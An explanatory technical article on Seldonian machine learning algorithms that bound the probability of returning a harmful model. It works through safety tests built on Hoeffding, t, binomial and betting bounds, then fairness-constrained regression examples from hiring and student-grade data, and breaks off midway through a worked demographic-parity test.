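# Seldonian Optimisation: Limiting the Probability That Machine Learning Returns a Harmful Model

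## What a Seldonian algorithm promises and how it is tested

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine-learning algorithm that limits the probability of returning a harmful model. The user defines unacceptable behaviour in measurable terms and sets the highest tolerable probability of getting a model that shows it. The algorithm then returns either a model or the message "No Solution Found" (NSF). The framework comes from a group around Philip Thomas at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It grew out of earlier algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, which replaced an existing way of deciding only when the data gave high confidence that the new one would do better. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues set out the framework in a 2017 preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, and gave the standard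 version in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in the journal Science in 2019. Later papers, listed in Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, extended it to populations that differ from the training data and to training data that an adversary has corrupted. Others have produced machine-checked proofs of the guarantees.

Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Asimov's robots obey Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a person. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas interprets the Laws as requiring certainty, which paralyses the robots because they can't be certain that an action will hurt nobody. Seldon's solution is to reason about safety using probabilities, and the algorithms do the same.

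### Constraining the algorithm

Ordinary machine learning starts from a set of possible models, Θ, and an objective function f that scores each of them. The aim is to find the model θ with the highest score:

maximise f(θ) over all θ in Θ

For a model that predicts university grades from entrance exams, f might be the negative of the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between predicted and actual grades over all future applicants. The data on future applicants is not yet available, so the algorithm estimates f from past records.

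A user who wants to rule out some harm can try removing the harmful models from Θ beforehand. That works only if the user can identify them, and nobody can tell from a neural network's weights whether it would make a robot injure someone. The user can instead subtract a penalty from f, equal to λ times the amount of harm. λ must be large enough to prevent the harm but small enough to keep the model useful, and finding such a value takes data analysis that many doctors or hiring managers aren't trained to do. Even with a well-chosen λ, the algorithm can return a harmful model that happens to look harmless on a small, unlucky sample. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the algorithm's designer, not its user, should be responsible for preventing harm.

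They therefore moved the search up a level. What they call a Seldonian optimisation problem describes the designer's goal, which is to find a good algorithm:

maximise f(a) over all algorithms a in A

subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each i = 1, …, n

A is the set of algorithms under consideration, D is the entire training data set, a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns when trained on D, and f now scores algorithms. Each of the n constraints has two parts. The constraint function g measures undesirable behaviour and is defined so that any value above zero is unacceptable. The allowed failure probability δ is the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model with g above zero. If a clinic will accept a bad outcome in at most 5% of cases, then g(θ) is the rate of bad outcomes under model θ, minus 0.05. That 0.05 is the tolerance, usually written ε, and is separate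 from δ even when both are 0.05.

The user has to define g but need not know its value for any model. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an introduction for general readers, explains that the user can type a formula, such as one requiring that the false negative rates for men and women differ by at most 0.1. If the problem is hard to express as a formula, the user can instead label past records by whether something went wrong in them.

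An algorithm is Seldonian if it satisfies every constraint, regardless of how well it does on f. It does not have to be the best algorithm in A, which is generally intractable to find.

The data are the only source of randomness in the constraint. If a user drew many complete training sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each with δ = 0.05, at most about 5% of the runs would return a model that violates the constraint. This probability is separate from any probability inside g. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, the user might set g so that a tumour classifier is acceptable only if it calls a malignant tumour benign with probability at most 0.1%. Here δ limits the chance that training produces a classifier that exceeds this error rate across patients.

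Some related methods limit an average instead. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that the expected loss stays below a chosen level, where the expectation is also taken over the data used to set the control. A procedure could satisfy an average limit of 5% by returning a model with 3% bad outcomes on nine data sets out of ten and a model with 20% on the tenth, since the average is 4.7%. A Seldonian constraint with the same limit and δ = 0.05 rules out this procedure, because one run in ten violates the limit. But the constraint doesn't limit how bad the rare violating models can be, unless the user adds a further constraint that does.

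### Why the probability cannot attach to a single model

Keeping the search over models and adding the condition Pr(θ is safe) ≥ 1 − δ would still require the user to know which models are safe. Once g is fixed, g(θ) is a definite number for any given model, even if it is unknown, so the probability that it is at most zero is either 0 or 1. The condition therefore reduces to choosing the best of the safe models.

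When harm is itself a matter of chance, Thomas and colleagues distinguish the probability that a model causes harm from the probability that an algorithm returns a model with a high probability of causing harm. The first is a fixed property of the model, and the user may never learn its value. A designer can control the second through how the algorithm uses data.

One might also replace the probability with a degree of confidence: test every model on the data, keep those that pass at confidence 1 − δ, and choose the best of them. Each test, taken alone, wrongly passes an unsafe model with probability at most δ. But the search needs only one wrong pass among many, and the probability of returning an unsafe model can rise as high as

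min(1, δ × the number of models)

With δ = 0.05 and ten unsafe models, the chance that at least one wrongly passes its test is at most 50%. If the tests erred independently, that chance would be about 40% with ten models and over 99% with a hundred. Training a regression or a neural network means choosing among infinitely many models.

Choosing by score can make the problem worse, because the models that bring the most reward are often the ones closest to the limit or beyond it. Prinster and colleagues point out that the natural habit of deploying the most aggressively optimised candidate that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate. They connect this with the "optimizer's curse" in decision analysis, where the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when the estimates are right on average.

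### Splitting, selecting and testing

The usual remedy is to test one model only, on data that played no part in choosing it. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* stresses that this is one design among many possible ones, but nearly all the published algorithms build on it. It runs as follows:

1. Split the data D at random into candidate data, D₁, and held-out data, D₂.
2. Candidate selection: use D₁ to choose a single model, the candidate θ_c.
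3. Safety test: use D₂ to compute an upper bound U on g(θ_c) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. If U is at most zero, return θ_c. Otherwise return NSF.

Returning a candidate is an error only if it is unacceptable, meaning that g(θ_c) is above zero. The algorithm returns such a candidate only if U is zero or below, which puts U below g(θ_c). Because U is a valid upper bound, this happens with probability at most δ. D₂ is independent of D₁, so this limit holds for every unacceptable candidate that D₁ might have produced, and therefore on average over all candidates.

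This argument holds however step 2 searches for a candidate. A careless search leads to more NSF answers but does not raise the probability of returning an unacceptable model. The argument does require that D₂ play no part in choosing the candidate. If a user gets NSF, changes the settings in response and tests the new candidate on the same D₂, then D₂ has influenced the choice, and the problem of many tests arises again.

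A good candidate selection therefore predicts whether a model will pass the test. The UMass Amherst page recommends maximising the estimated objective on D₁ among the models likely to pass. It predicts the test result by computing the same upper bound from D₁, but with the size of D₂ in the formula. This prediction tends to be too optimistic when the objective and the constraint conflict, because the search then selects models that look acceptable on D₁ by chance. To correct for this, the page doubles the margin in the prediction, which it calls a hack, and keeps the ordinary margin in the test itself.

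Researchers have not settled how to split the data between candidate selection and the safety test. Thomas and colleagues used 20% for candidate selection and 80% for the test in their regression algorithms. The code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% and 60%, but the page describes this choice as arbitrary and the best split as an open question. Holding out more data narrows the margin in the test but leaves less data for finding a good model to test.

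NSF counts as safe by definition, i.e. g(NSF) ≤ 0. (The 2017 preprint reverses the inequality, evidently by mistake, since it treats an algorithm that always returns NSF as Seldonian.) This convention makes sense when an existing way of making decisions can stay in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to language models and leaves the next step to the practitioner, who may go back to the base model. When there is no fallback and someone has to decide, returning NSF can itself cause harm, and Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may then be unworkable. An algorithm can return NSF because it has too little data, or because the user has asked for something impossible, such as a model that satisfies two incompatible definitions of fairness.

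An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy every constraint but be useless. Experiments therefore report both the solution rate, how often the algorithm returns a model, and the failure rate, how often it returns a model that violates the constraint. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, gives a small demonstration with invented house prices and a constraint requiring similar accuracy in two postal districts. Ordinary linear regression always returned a model and always violated the constraint. The Seldonian algorithm never violated it, but it returned no model until it had roughly 1,000 data points, and its predictions were less accurate. Such a demonstration can expose a faulty implementation, but the guarantee rests on the upper bound in step 3.

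### Two upper bounds and what they assume

Let z̄ be the average of m measurements on held-out data, each an unbiased estimate of the quantity that the user wants to limit. The first of the two common bounds comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

U = z̄ + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here b is the width of the range in which each measurement must lie. The second comes from Student's t-test:

U = z̄ + (s / √m) × t

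where s is the standard deviation of the measurements in the sample and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

Both bounds assume that the measurements are independent and come from one distribution. They apply to the model in use only if that distribution matches the cases the model will encounter. The only other assumption in Hoeffding's inequality is the known range b. Its margin is wide because it must hold for every possible distribution within that range, including the worst case. The t bound uses the observed spread and is usually much tighter, but it is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, this is nearly true for large samples.

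A clinic with 1,250 records might hold out 80% of them, or 1,000 cases. Under the candidate model, 30 of these cases, or 3%, end badly. The limit on the rate of bad outcomes is 5%, and δ is 0.05. Each case scores 1 if it ends badly and 0 if not, so b is 1. Hoeffding's margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.87 percentage points. For the t bound, s is about 0.171 and t about 1.646, which gives a margin of 0.89 points. Yes-or-no outcomes also allow a third bound, the exact binomial bound, which is the highest true rate at which the probability of 30 or fewer bad cases in 1,000 is at least 5%.

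| Bound | Upper bound at 30 bad cases | Answer at a limit of 5% | Most bad cases that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 6.87% | NSF | 11 |
| Student's t | 3.89% | Model returned | 39 |
| Exact binomial | 4.05% | Model returned | 38 |

Whether the same model passes on the same data therefore depends on which bound the test uses. With Hoeffding's bound, the model would pass at an observed rate of 3% only if the margin shrank to 2 percentage points, which would take about 3,750 held-out cases.

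The last column shows how approximate the t bound is here. A model whose true rate is just above 5% will produce 39 or fewer bad cases in 1,000 about 6% of the time, so the real failure probability is slightly over the 5% that the user allowed. The gap grows when the harm is rare. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and none of the 1,000 cases ends badly. The sample then has no spread, so s is zero, the t bound is 0%, and the model passes. Yet a model with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, produces no bad cases in 1,000 about 13.5% of the time. The exact binomial bound for zero bad cases is 0.3%, which is above the limit, so with that bound the algorithm would return NSF.

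A quasi-Seldonian algorithm has the same form as a Seldonian one, but its guarantee holds only approximately, because it relies on a convenient assumption such as a normally distributed sample mean. Of the two regression algorithms that Thomas and colleagues present, NDLR is Seldonian and uses Hoeffding's inequality, while QNDLR is quasi-Seldonian and uses the t-test. They defend quasi-Seldonian algorithms because strict bounds can require more data than is available, and because medical research routinely relies on t-tests. They also ask designers to state their assumptions, and not to relabel a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by declaring it fit only for normally distributed data, since real data will be only roughly normal. Seldonian ML follows this advice in a tutorial for its own software, describing the algorithms there as technically quasi-Seldonian because they use the t-test.

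The clinic doesn't have to choose between the two, because the exact binomial bound is both strict and nearly as tight as the t bound. But the binomial bound works only for counts of yes-or-no outcomes, and many constraint functions are averages of continuous quantities, such as prediction errors or blood sugar scores.

### Several constraints at once

In the Seldonian optimisation problem, each constraint has its own δ, which limits the probability of returning a model that violates that constraint. Two constraints with δ = 0.05 each may fail on different data sets, so the definition allows as many as 10% of runs to return a model that violates at least one of them. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so a user who wants both constraints to hold at once with probability at least 95% can give each a δ of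 0.025. Thomas and colleagues also describe defining a single g, with one δ, that equals 0 when both conditions hold and 1 otherwise. The designer must still find a valid way to test this combined g.

The sum of the δs is a conservative bound when the test returns a single candidate only if it passes every constraint. A candidate that violates the second constraint is returned only if the second bound errs, so the overall failure probability cannot exceed the largest single δ. The union bound is harder to avoid when one g combines several estimates. An upper limit on the difference between two groups' error rates, for example, may use an upper bound for one group and a lower bound for the other. The limit is valid when both bounds hold, and dividing δ between them keeps the probability that either fails to at most δ.

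Dividing δ among more constraints widens the margin slowly, because δ enters Hoeffding's formula only through a logarithm. With 1,000 held-out cases, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for one constraint at 0.05, 4.3 for two at 0.025 each, and 5.1 for ten at 0.005 each.

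## Predicting job applicants' ability without favouring a group

Thomas and colleagues introduced their regression algorithms with an invented hiring problem. Because they generated the data, they knew how every model would really behave and could count how often an algorithm returned a bad one.

An employer wants to predict applicants' ability from a single score for the quality of each résumé. It has records of 1,000 past applicants, which give each one's résumé score, the ability they later showed, and their group, A or B. The groups are equally large. Ability is normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is +1 in group A and −1 in group B. The résumé score equals ability plus random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The employer doesn't know these distributions and won't know which group a new applicant belongs to.

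The algorithm fits a straight line, ŷ = θ₁x + θ₂, which turns a résumé score x into a predicted ability ŷ. The undesirable behaviour is overrating one group while underrating the other. Thomas and colleagues measure it by the gap between the groups' average errors:

d(θ) = E[ŷ − Y | group A] − E[ŷ − Y | group B]

where Y is true ability. A negative gap means that the line favours group B. The constraint function is g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε, so a line is acceptable if the gap is at most ε in either direction. An acceptable line may still give group A higher predictions on average, because its members do have higher ability.

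### Why least squares favours group B

Ordinary least squares chooses the line with the smallest mean squared error. With unlimited data, its slope is the covariance of score and ability divided by the variance of the score. Ability has a variance of 1 within each group, and the difference between the group means adds another 1, for a total of 2. The noise raises the variance of the score to 3 but leaves the covariance at 2. The slope is therefore 2/3, and the intercept is 0 because score and ability both average zero.

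Members of group A have an average score of +1, so the line predicts an average ability of 2/3, while their true average is 1. Their average error is −1/3. Group B's average error is +1/3, so the gap is −2/3, or about −0.67. Thomas and colleagues fitted lines to 10,000 simulated training sets of 1,000 applicants each and also found an average gap of −0.67.

Noise in the résumé scores causes this. A high score is partly luck, so the most accurate line pulls every prediction towards the overall average of zero. This lowers the predictions for group A, whose members are mostly above average, and raises them for group B.

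Several more familiar explanations for the gap fail. Neither group is a minority, the records are accurate, more data would not help, and the line does not use an applicant's group as an input. The restriction to a straight line does not explain the gap either. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues argue that 2x/3 is the best of all predictors, including curved ones. This is slightly wrong, since the best predictor is x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2), a gentle S-shaped curve, but its gap is still about −0.65.

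Fitting a separate line to each group would remove the gap and reduce the mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.5. But the employer would have to know each new applicant's group, which a résumé may not show. The separate lines would also predict one point more ability for an applicant from group A than for one from group B with an identical résumé. With little data, separate lines can still favour a group. Thomas and colleagues constructed a different pair of groups for which separate lines, each fitted to five people, left an average gap of 0.42.

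With a single line, the employer can narrow the gap only by making the slope steeper than 2/3. For a line through the origin with slope θ, the gap is 2θ − 2 and the mean squared error is 3θ² − 4θ + 2:

| Slope | Gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Keeping the gap within 0.1 therefore raises the squared error by at least 36%, whichever algorithm finds the line.

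The steeper line ranks applicants in the same order as the least-squares line, so an employer that interviews the top tenth would choose the same people with either. The slope matters when there is a fixed cut-off. If the employer interviews everyone with a predicted ability of at least 1, applicants need a résumé score of 1.5 under the least-squares line and about 1.05 under the line with slope 0.95.

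The steeper line also widens the difference between the groups' average predictions, from 1.33 to 1.9. A user might want this difference to be small as well, but the groups' true abilities differ by 2, so no line can keep both quantities near zero. Given both constraints, a Seldonian algorithm should return NSF with high probability.

### Penalties and chance constraints

The employer could instead add a penalty to the quantity that least squares minimises:

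mean squared error + λ|d(θ)|

Thomas and colleagues simulated this for a range of weights λ and found that λ had to be about 4.9 to bring the average gap down to 0.1. At half that weight the gap was well above 0.1, and at double the predictions were needlessly inaccurate. They could find the right value only because they could generate as much data as they liked.

A value of λ chosen for one program may also be wrong for another. With unlimited data, the formula above gives a gap of 0.1 at λ = 0.85, and any λ of 1 or more removes the gap. The simulation presumably scaled the two terms differently from the printed formula. A user who copied the value 4.9 into a program that followed the formula would get the line with slope 1 and lose accuracy to a stricter limit than they wanted.

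The tolerance ε is easier to choose than λ because it is measured in points of ability, the same units as the harm. An employer can discuss whether a gap of a tenth of a point is acceptable before seeing any data. The parameter λ sets how much extra squared error to accept in return for a smaller gap, and a sensible value depends on how much error the available models make.

Chance-constrained programming, which Charnes and Cooper helped to pioneer in 1959, limits a probability directly:

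minimise f(θ) subject to Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f is a cost function, and W represents the uncertain circumstances in which the model will operate. The probability describes how often a fixed model behaves badly as those circumstances vary, whereas in a Seldonian constraint the training data vary. In the standard version, the user must know the distribution of W. An employer who knew the joint distribution of scores, abilities and groups could calculate, without any training data, that the acceptable slopes run from 0.95 to 1.05. Some variants require only a set of distributions that contains the true one, or a supply of samples, but Thomas and colleagues found none that could express the hiring constraint. Robust optimisation, which guards against the worst of several possible environments, works well only if the user can supply a small set of environments that includes the real one.

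### NDLR and QNDLR line by line

NDLR, short for non-discriminatory linear regression, takes the records, ε, δ and a range b for Hoeffding's inequality. It then does the following:

1. Put 20% of the records into D₁ and 80% into D₂.
2. Using D₁, choose the line θ_c with the lowest mean squared error among those predicted to pass the safety test.
3. In D₂, pair each applicant from group A with one from group B, and subtract the errors that θ_c makes on them: Zᵢ = (error for the i-th applicant in A) − (error for the i-th applicant in B).
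4. Compute Hoeffding upper bounds on the mean of Z and on the mean of −Z, each with δ/2 in place of δ.
5. If the larger bound is at most ε, return θ_c. Otherwise return NSF.

Step 3 pairs applicants because the bounds apply to an average of independent, unbiased estimates of the gap. A single applicant belongs to only one group, so each estimate needs a pair, with one applicant from each group. If one group is larger, the method discards the surplus, so 900 applicants from A and 100 from B give the test only 100 estimates.

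Step 4 uses two bounds because the gap may be too large in either direction. Thomas and colleagues split δ between these bounds, following the union bound, but this is stricter than necessary. A line can't favour both groups at once, so an unacceptable line would pass only if the bound for the direction of its gap were wrong. Using the full δ for each bound would keep the failure probability within δ and would need about 19% less held-out data with Hoeffding's inequality, or 30% less with the t-test.

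The value b should be the range of Z, the difference between two prediction errors. Thomas and colleagues describe it in one place as the range of a single prediction error and in another as the largest size of an error. If scores and abilities all lie between −3 and 3, a line with slope 1 can be wrong by up to 6 points in either direction, so Z can lie anywhere between −12 and 12, and b must be 24. A user who followed the paper's descriptions would enter 12 or 6 and get a margin too narrow to support the guarantee.

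Step 2 has to search among lines, many of which would fail the test. The algorithm gives each line a score and looks for the lowest. It first uses D₁ to predict the upper bound that the test would compute for the line. If the predicted bound is at most ε, the score is the line's mean squared error. Otherwise, the score is b² plus the amount by which the predicted bound exceeds ε. Since no squared error exceeds b², every line predicted to fail scores higher than every line predicted to pass. Among the lines predicted to fail, the score falls as the predicted bound approaches ε, which guides the search towards lines predicted to pass. Thomas and colleagues searched by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the line in the direction that lowers its score. This takes much more computation than ordinary least squares.

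QNDLR follows the same steps with the t-test instead of Hoeffding's inequality, and it doubles the margin when predicting the test result. The preprint also widened NDLR's predicted margin, by a factor of √2. The formula printed in 2019 does not widen it, although the accompanying text still calls the prediction conservative. This difference affects only how often NDLR returns a line.

With plenty of data, both algorithms return lines with a gap just inside ε, where the squared error is lowest. An employer may prefer a smaller gap, so another variant, QNDLR(λ), adds a penalty on discrimination to the quantity minimised in step 2 and keeps the safety test. A badly chosen λ reduces accuracy or leads to more NSF answers, but does not weaken the guarantee.

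Both algorithms can use measures of harm other than this gap. Thomas and colleagues give a general version in which the user supplies any function that produces independent, unbiased estimates of the harm.

### Results of the trials

Thomas and colleagues compared the algorithms over 200 trials, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and training sets of 100 to 1,000,000 applicants. NDLR never returned a line with a gap above 0.1, but it needed about 300,000 applicants to return a line in more than half the trials. QNDLR needed about 10,000 and kept its failure rate below 5%. Both produced less accurate lines than ordinary least squares, which minimises error without limiting the gap.

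They also tested penalised regression with λ set to 2, 4 and 8. It always returned a line. With little data, that line often broke the limit, even when λ was about right on average, because a small sample can make an unfair line look fair by chance.

NDLR needs so much data mostly because it uses Hoeffding's inequality. With b = 24 and half of δ on each side, the margin shrinks to 0.1 only when the test has about 106,000 pairs, which requires about 266,000 applicants. With fewer applicants, NDLR can't return even a line whose measured gap is exactly zero. The employer also gets far more certainty than it asked for. The paired errors have a standard deviation of only about 1.4, so Hoeffding's margin is about 23 times the standard error of the measured gap. NDLR would return an unacceptable line only if the measured gap were wrong by at least that much, which in practice never happens.

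The t-test's margin is about two standard errors, so a line with no measured gap can pass with about 1,900 applicants. QNDLR needs more than that mainly because it has trouble finding such a line. With 2,000 applicants, D₁ contains only 400, and the gap measured on them is typically off by about 0.1, as much as the entire tolerance. The search therefore often proposes a line that looks fair on D₁ but fails the test on D₂. A more even split of the data might well have worked better for QNDLR here.

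### What δ leaves open

One objection to the definition of a Seldonian algorithm is that an algorithm can satisfy every constraint by always returning NSF, as NDLR does in the trials with 100,000 applicants. Thomas and colleagues reply that the designer must also aim for a high f, and that a sensible f gives such an algorithm a low score.

This answers the objection to the optimisation problem but not the objection to the label "Seldonian", because the label does not depend on f. The designer also has to decide how bad it is to return no line, because in the hiring problem f is the negative of the mean squared error, which is undefined without a line.

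Thomas and colleagues reject falling back on ordinary least squares whenever data are scarce. They mention an alternative with a weaker guarantee, in which the algorithm could return a model unless someone could use the same data to show with high confidence that the model breaks the limit. Such an algorithm could give an answer with any amount of data, but it reverses the burden of proof, and with very little data almost any line would pass. They do not find its guarantee satisfying.

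A more serious limit is that the guarantee does not bound the share of returned lines that are unacceptable. Suppose the trivial algorithm is changed to return the least-squares line with probability 0.05 and NSF otherwise. It returns an unacceptable line with probability at most 0.05, so it is Seldonian at δ = 0.05. But with a reasonable amount of data, nearly every line it returns is unacceptable.

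This is possible because δ limits the probability that the algorithm returns a model *and* the model is unacceptable. It does not limit the probability that a model is unacceptable *given that* the algorithm returned it. The two are related as follows:

Pr(unacceptable, given returned) = Pr(returned and unacceptable) / solution rate ≤ δ / solution rate

If 1,000 employers, each with its own data, use an algorithm with δ = 0.05 and a solution rate of 10%, about 100 of them receive a model. The guarantee allows up to 50 unacceptable models among the 1,000 runs, so half of the models in use could break the limit. That share could be at most 10% at a solution rate of 50%, and at most 5% at a solution rate of 100%. At a solution rate of 5% or below, the guarantee allows every returned model to break the limit.

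The second probability is the one that matters to an employer that has just received a model, but the employer usually can't calculate the limit on it because it has run the algorithm only once and doesn't know the solution rate for data like its own.

The true share of returned lines that are unacceptable may be far below the limit. For QNDLR with 2,500 applicants, a rough calculation gives a solution rate of about 10%, but only about 1% of the returned lines have a gap above 0.1. With so little data, the search aims for a gap of zero, in the middle of the acceptable range, and a line with a gap far from zero seldom passes the test. The danger is greatest when nearly all candidates are unacceptable. If the user has set an impossible constraint, for example, the few models that pass the test are all unacceptable.

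A user who expects a low solution rate can choose a smaller δ. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 widens Hoeffding's margin in NDLR by only 27%. However, the wider margin also lowers the solution rate, so the limit on the share of unacceptable models falls by less than a factor of ten.

### Tighter bounds on a mean

The Seldonian definition accepts any valid upper bound, so a better one can replace Hoeffding's inequality without other changes to NDLR. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, review several that hold for every distribution on a known range. One is the empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009:

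U = z̄ + s √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

The symbols have the same meanings as in the earlier bounds. The range b appears only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/m rather than 1/√m, so with large samples the margin depends mostly on how much the measurements vary. In the hiring problem, a line with no measured gap would need about 14,000 applicants to pass under this bound, instead of 266,000.

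Phan and colleagues were mainly interested in small samples, for which the t-test is least reliable. They give an example of a skewed distribution whose sample mean is still visibly skewed after 80 observations. Their method builds on Anderson's 1969 bound, which draws a band around the observed distribution wide enough to contain the true one with high probability. The upper bound is the largest mean of any distribution that fits inside the band. One version of the new bound is never looser than Anderson's, and therefore never looser than Hoeffding's at the usual values of δ. For yes-or-no outcomes it equals the exact binomial bound. They report that Anderson's bound is also usually tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound, except when the sample is large and the measurements vary little compared with their range, as in the hiring problem.

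More recent methods derive bounds from betting. In the clinic example from the previous section, 30 of 1,000 held-out cases ended badly, the limit was 5%, and the model failed Hoeffding's test. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true rate is below 5%. After each case, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + 0.4 × (0.05 − z)

where z is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one. A good outcome multiplies the wealth by 1.02 and a bad one by 0.62. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the bet would be fair, because 0.95 × 1.02 + 0.05 × 0.62 = 1. At any higher rate the gambler would lose money on average. By Markov's inequality, wealth that starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ending at 20 or more. The test therefore accepts the model if the final wealth is at least 20, and the failure probability is at most 0.05.

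With 30 bad outcomes, the gambler ends with about 130 units and the model passes. It would pass with up to 33 bad outcomes, compared with 11 under Hoeffding's bound and 38 under the exact binomial bound. Unlike the binomial bound, betting also works for continuous measurements. The stake, 0.4 in this example, may change from case to case but must not depend on outcomes the gambler hasn't yet seen.

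Much recent research concerns how to choose the stake. In *STaR-Bets* (2025), Voráček and Orabona recalculate it as data arrive, based on how much the gambler still needs to reach the target. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, show that these intervals remain wider than necessary even with large samples. Their rule sets each stake using the gambler's current wealth, the number of observations left and the variance so far. They prove that for independent data from one distribution, their interval's width approaches that of the usual normal approximation, while the guarantee holds at every sample size.

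In their simulations, the rule gave narrower intervals than *STaR-Bets* for every distribution tested once the sample was large enough. Its intervals were about as narrow as those from a method by Gaffke, which had been the tightest known. A version that draws its acceptance threshold at random gave narrower intervals than both. Randomisation would be awkward in a safety test, since the same model could pass or fail on the same data depending on the threshold drawn.

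For each bound, the table gives the smallest number of applicants at which a line with no measured gap could pass in the hiring problem. These numbers assume that 80% of the data is held out, as in NDLR, and that each side of the bound uses δ/2.

| Bound | Applicants needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 266,000 | Strict |
| Empirical Bernstein | 14,000 | Strict |
| Betting with a fixed stake of 0.05 | 3,700 | Strict |
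| Student's t | 1,900 | Approximate |

The rule by Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas should come closer to the last row, though only a simulation could show how close it gets at this sample size. Thomas and colleagues defended quasi-Seldonian algorithms partly because strict bounds can require impractical amounts of data. That argument is much weaker in this problem. Compared with the t-test, a strict guarantee needs about 140 times as much data if it uses Hoeffding's inequality, but only about twice as much if it uses a simple bet.

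All the strict bounds in the table depend on knowing the range of the data. Thomas and colleagues assume that résumé scores and abilities lie between −3 and 3, but they draw them from normal distributions, which have no limits, and about 8% of the scores fall outside that range. Strictly speaking, even NDLR's guarantee does not cover the data they tested it on. An employer could cut off extreme values, but the guarantee would then apply to the gap in the altered data.

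## Predicting student grades under several definitions of fairness

Thomas and colleagues also tested their algorithms on real records from 43,303 university students in Brazil. The data contain each student's scores on nine entrance exams, grade point average (GPA) over the first three semesters, and gender, recorded as male or female. GPA runs from 0 (straight Fs) to 4.0 (straight As). A university could use predicted grades to filter applications, much as some employers filter résumés.

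### Limiting the gap in predicted grades

The first experiment used QNDLR, the quasi-Seldonian regression algorithm from the hiring problem, with ε and δ both set to 0.05. The gap is the average prediction error for women minus the average error for men. A gap of −0.27 means a method underrates women by 0.27 grade points relative to men.

| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
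| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Penalised regression, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Penalised regression, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| QNDLR | 0.03 |
| QNDLR with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| QNDLR with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

All the methods predicted grades from exam scores alone. The standard methods predicted grades that were too low for women, because women in these data tended to earn better grades than men with similar scores. Neural networks and random forests can fit curved relationships, but they left almost the same gap between men and women as a straight line did. Most of the students' grades are near the top of the scale, so Thomas and colleagues consider a gap of 0.27 large.

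The positive gaps for QNDLR would mean that it slightly favoured women, but Thomas and colleagues may have dropped a minus sign. The most accurate line within the limit should still favour men a little, and they mention that one version of QNDLR overrated men by more than 0.025. The gap is within the limit either way. QNDLR had a slightly higher squared error than the standard methods, so it did not predict grades better overall.

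Penalised regression with λ = 1 did about as well as QNDLR. But the right λ in the hiring simulation was about 4.9, and a user who compared several values on held-out data would again face the multiple-testing problem.

Thomas and colleagues evaluated the methods by leave-one-out cross-validation. They trained each method on all students but one, predicted that student's grade, and repeated this for every student. QNDLR returned a model all 43,303 times. But any two of the training sets share 43,301 of their 43,302 students, so the runs are not independent and amount to a single trial on one data set. δ concerns how often an algorithm fails over fresh data sets. For the same reason, the experiment can't support the paper's claim that penalised regression with λ = 1 breaks the limit more than 5% of the time.

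### Typing a constraint

For a second experiment, Thomas and colleagues turned the task into a yes-or-no question: will the student's GPA be at least 3.0? Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness for decisions of this kind, and most of them compare a few rates between groups:

- The positive rate (PR) is the share of a group that the classifier predicts will reach 3.0.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share predicted to reach 3.0 among those who don't.
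- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share predicted to fall short among those who do reach 3.0.

QNDLR needs independent, unbiased estimates of the harm. These are easy to get for a difference between two rates but not for a ratio, since dividing one estimated rate by another gives a biased estimate of the true ratio. UMass' *Advanced Topics* describes a solution by Stephen Giguere, who co-wrote the 2019 paper. The user types a formula made of named rates, and the program computes a confidence interval for each rate and combines these into an interval for g.

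Demographic parity, for example, requires similar positive rates in both groups. A user who accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points can type:

`abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15`

Here `(PR | [M])` is the positive rate among men. Suppose the held-out data contain 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and the candidate classifier predicts success for 1,100 of the men (55%) and 940 of the women (47%). With δ = 0.05, the safety test works as follows:

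1. Find out which bounds the formula needs. The difference could be too large in either direction, so both rates need a lower and an upper bound.
2. Divide δ among the four bounds, which gives each 0.0125.
3. Compute the intervals. Hoeffding's margin is √(ln 80 / 4,000), or 3.3 points, so the men's rate lies between 51.7% and 58.3% and the women's between 43.7% and 50.3%.
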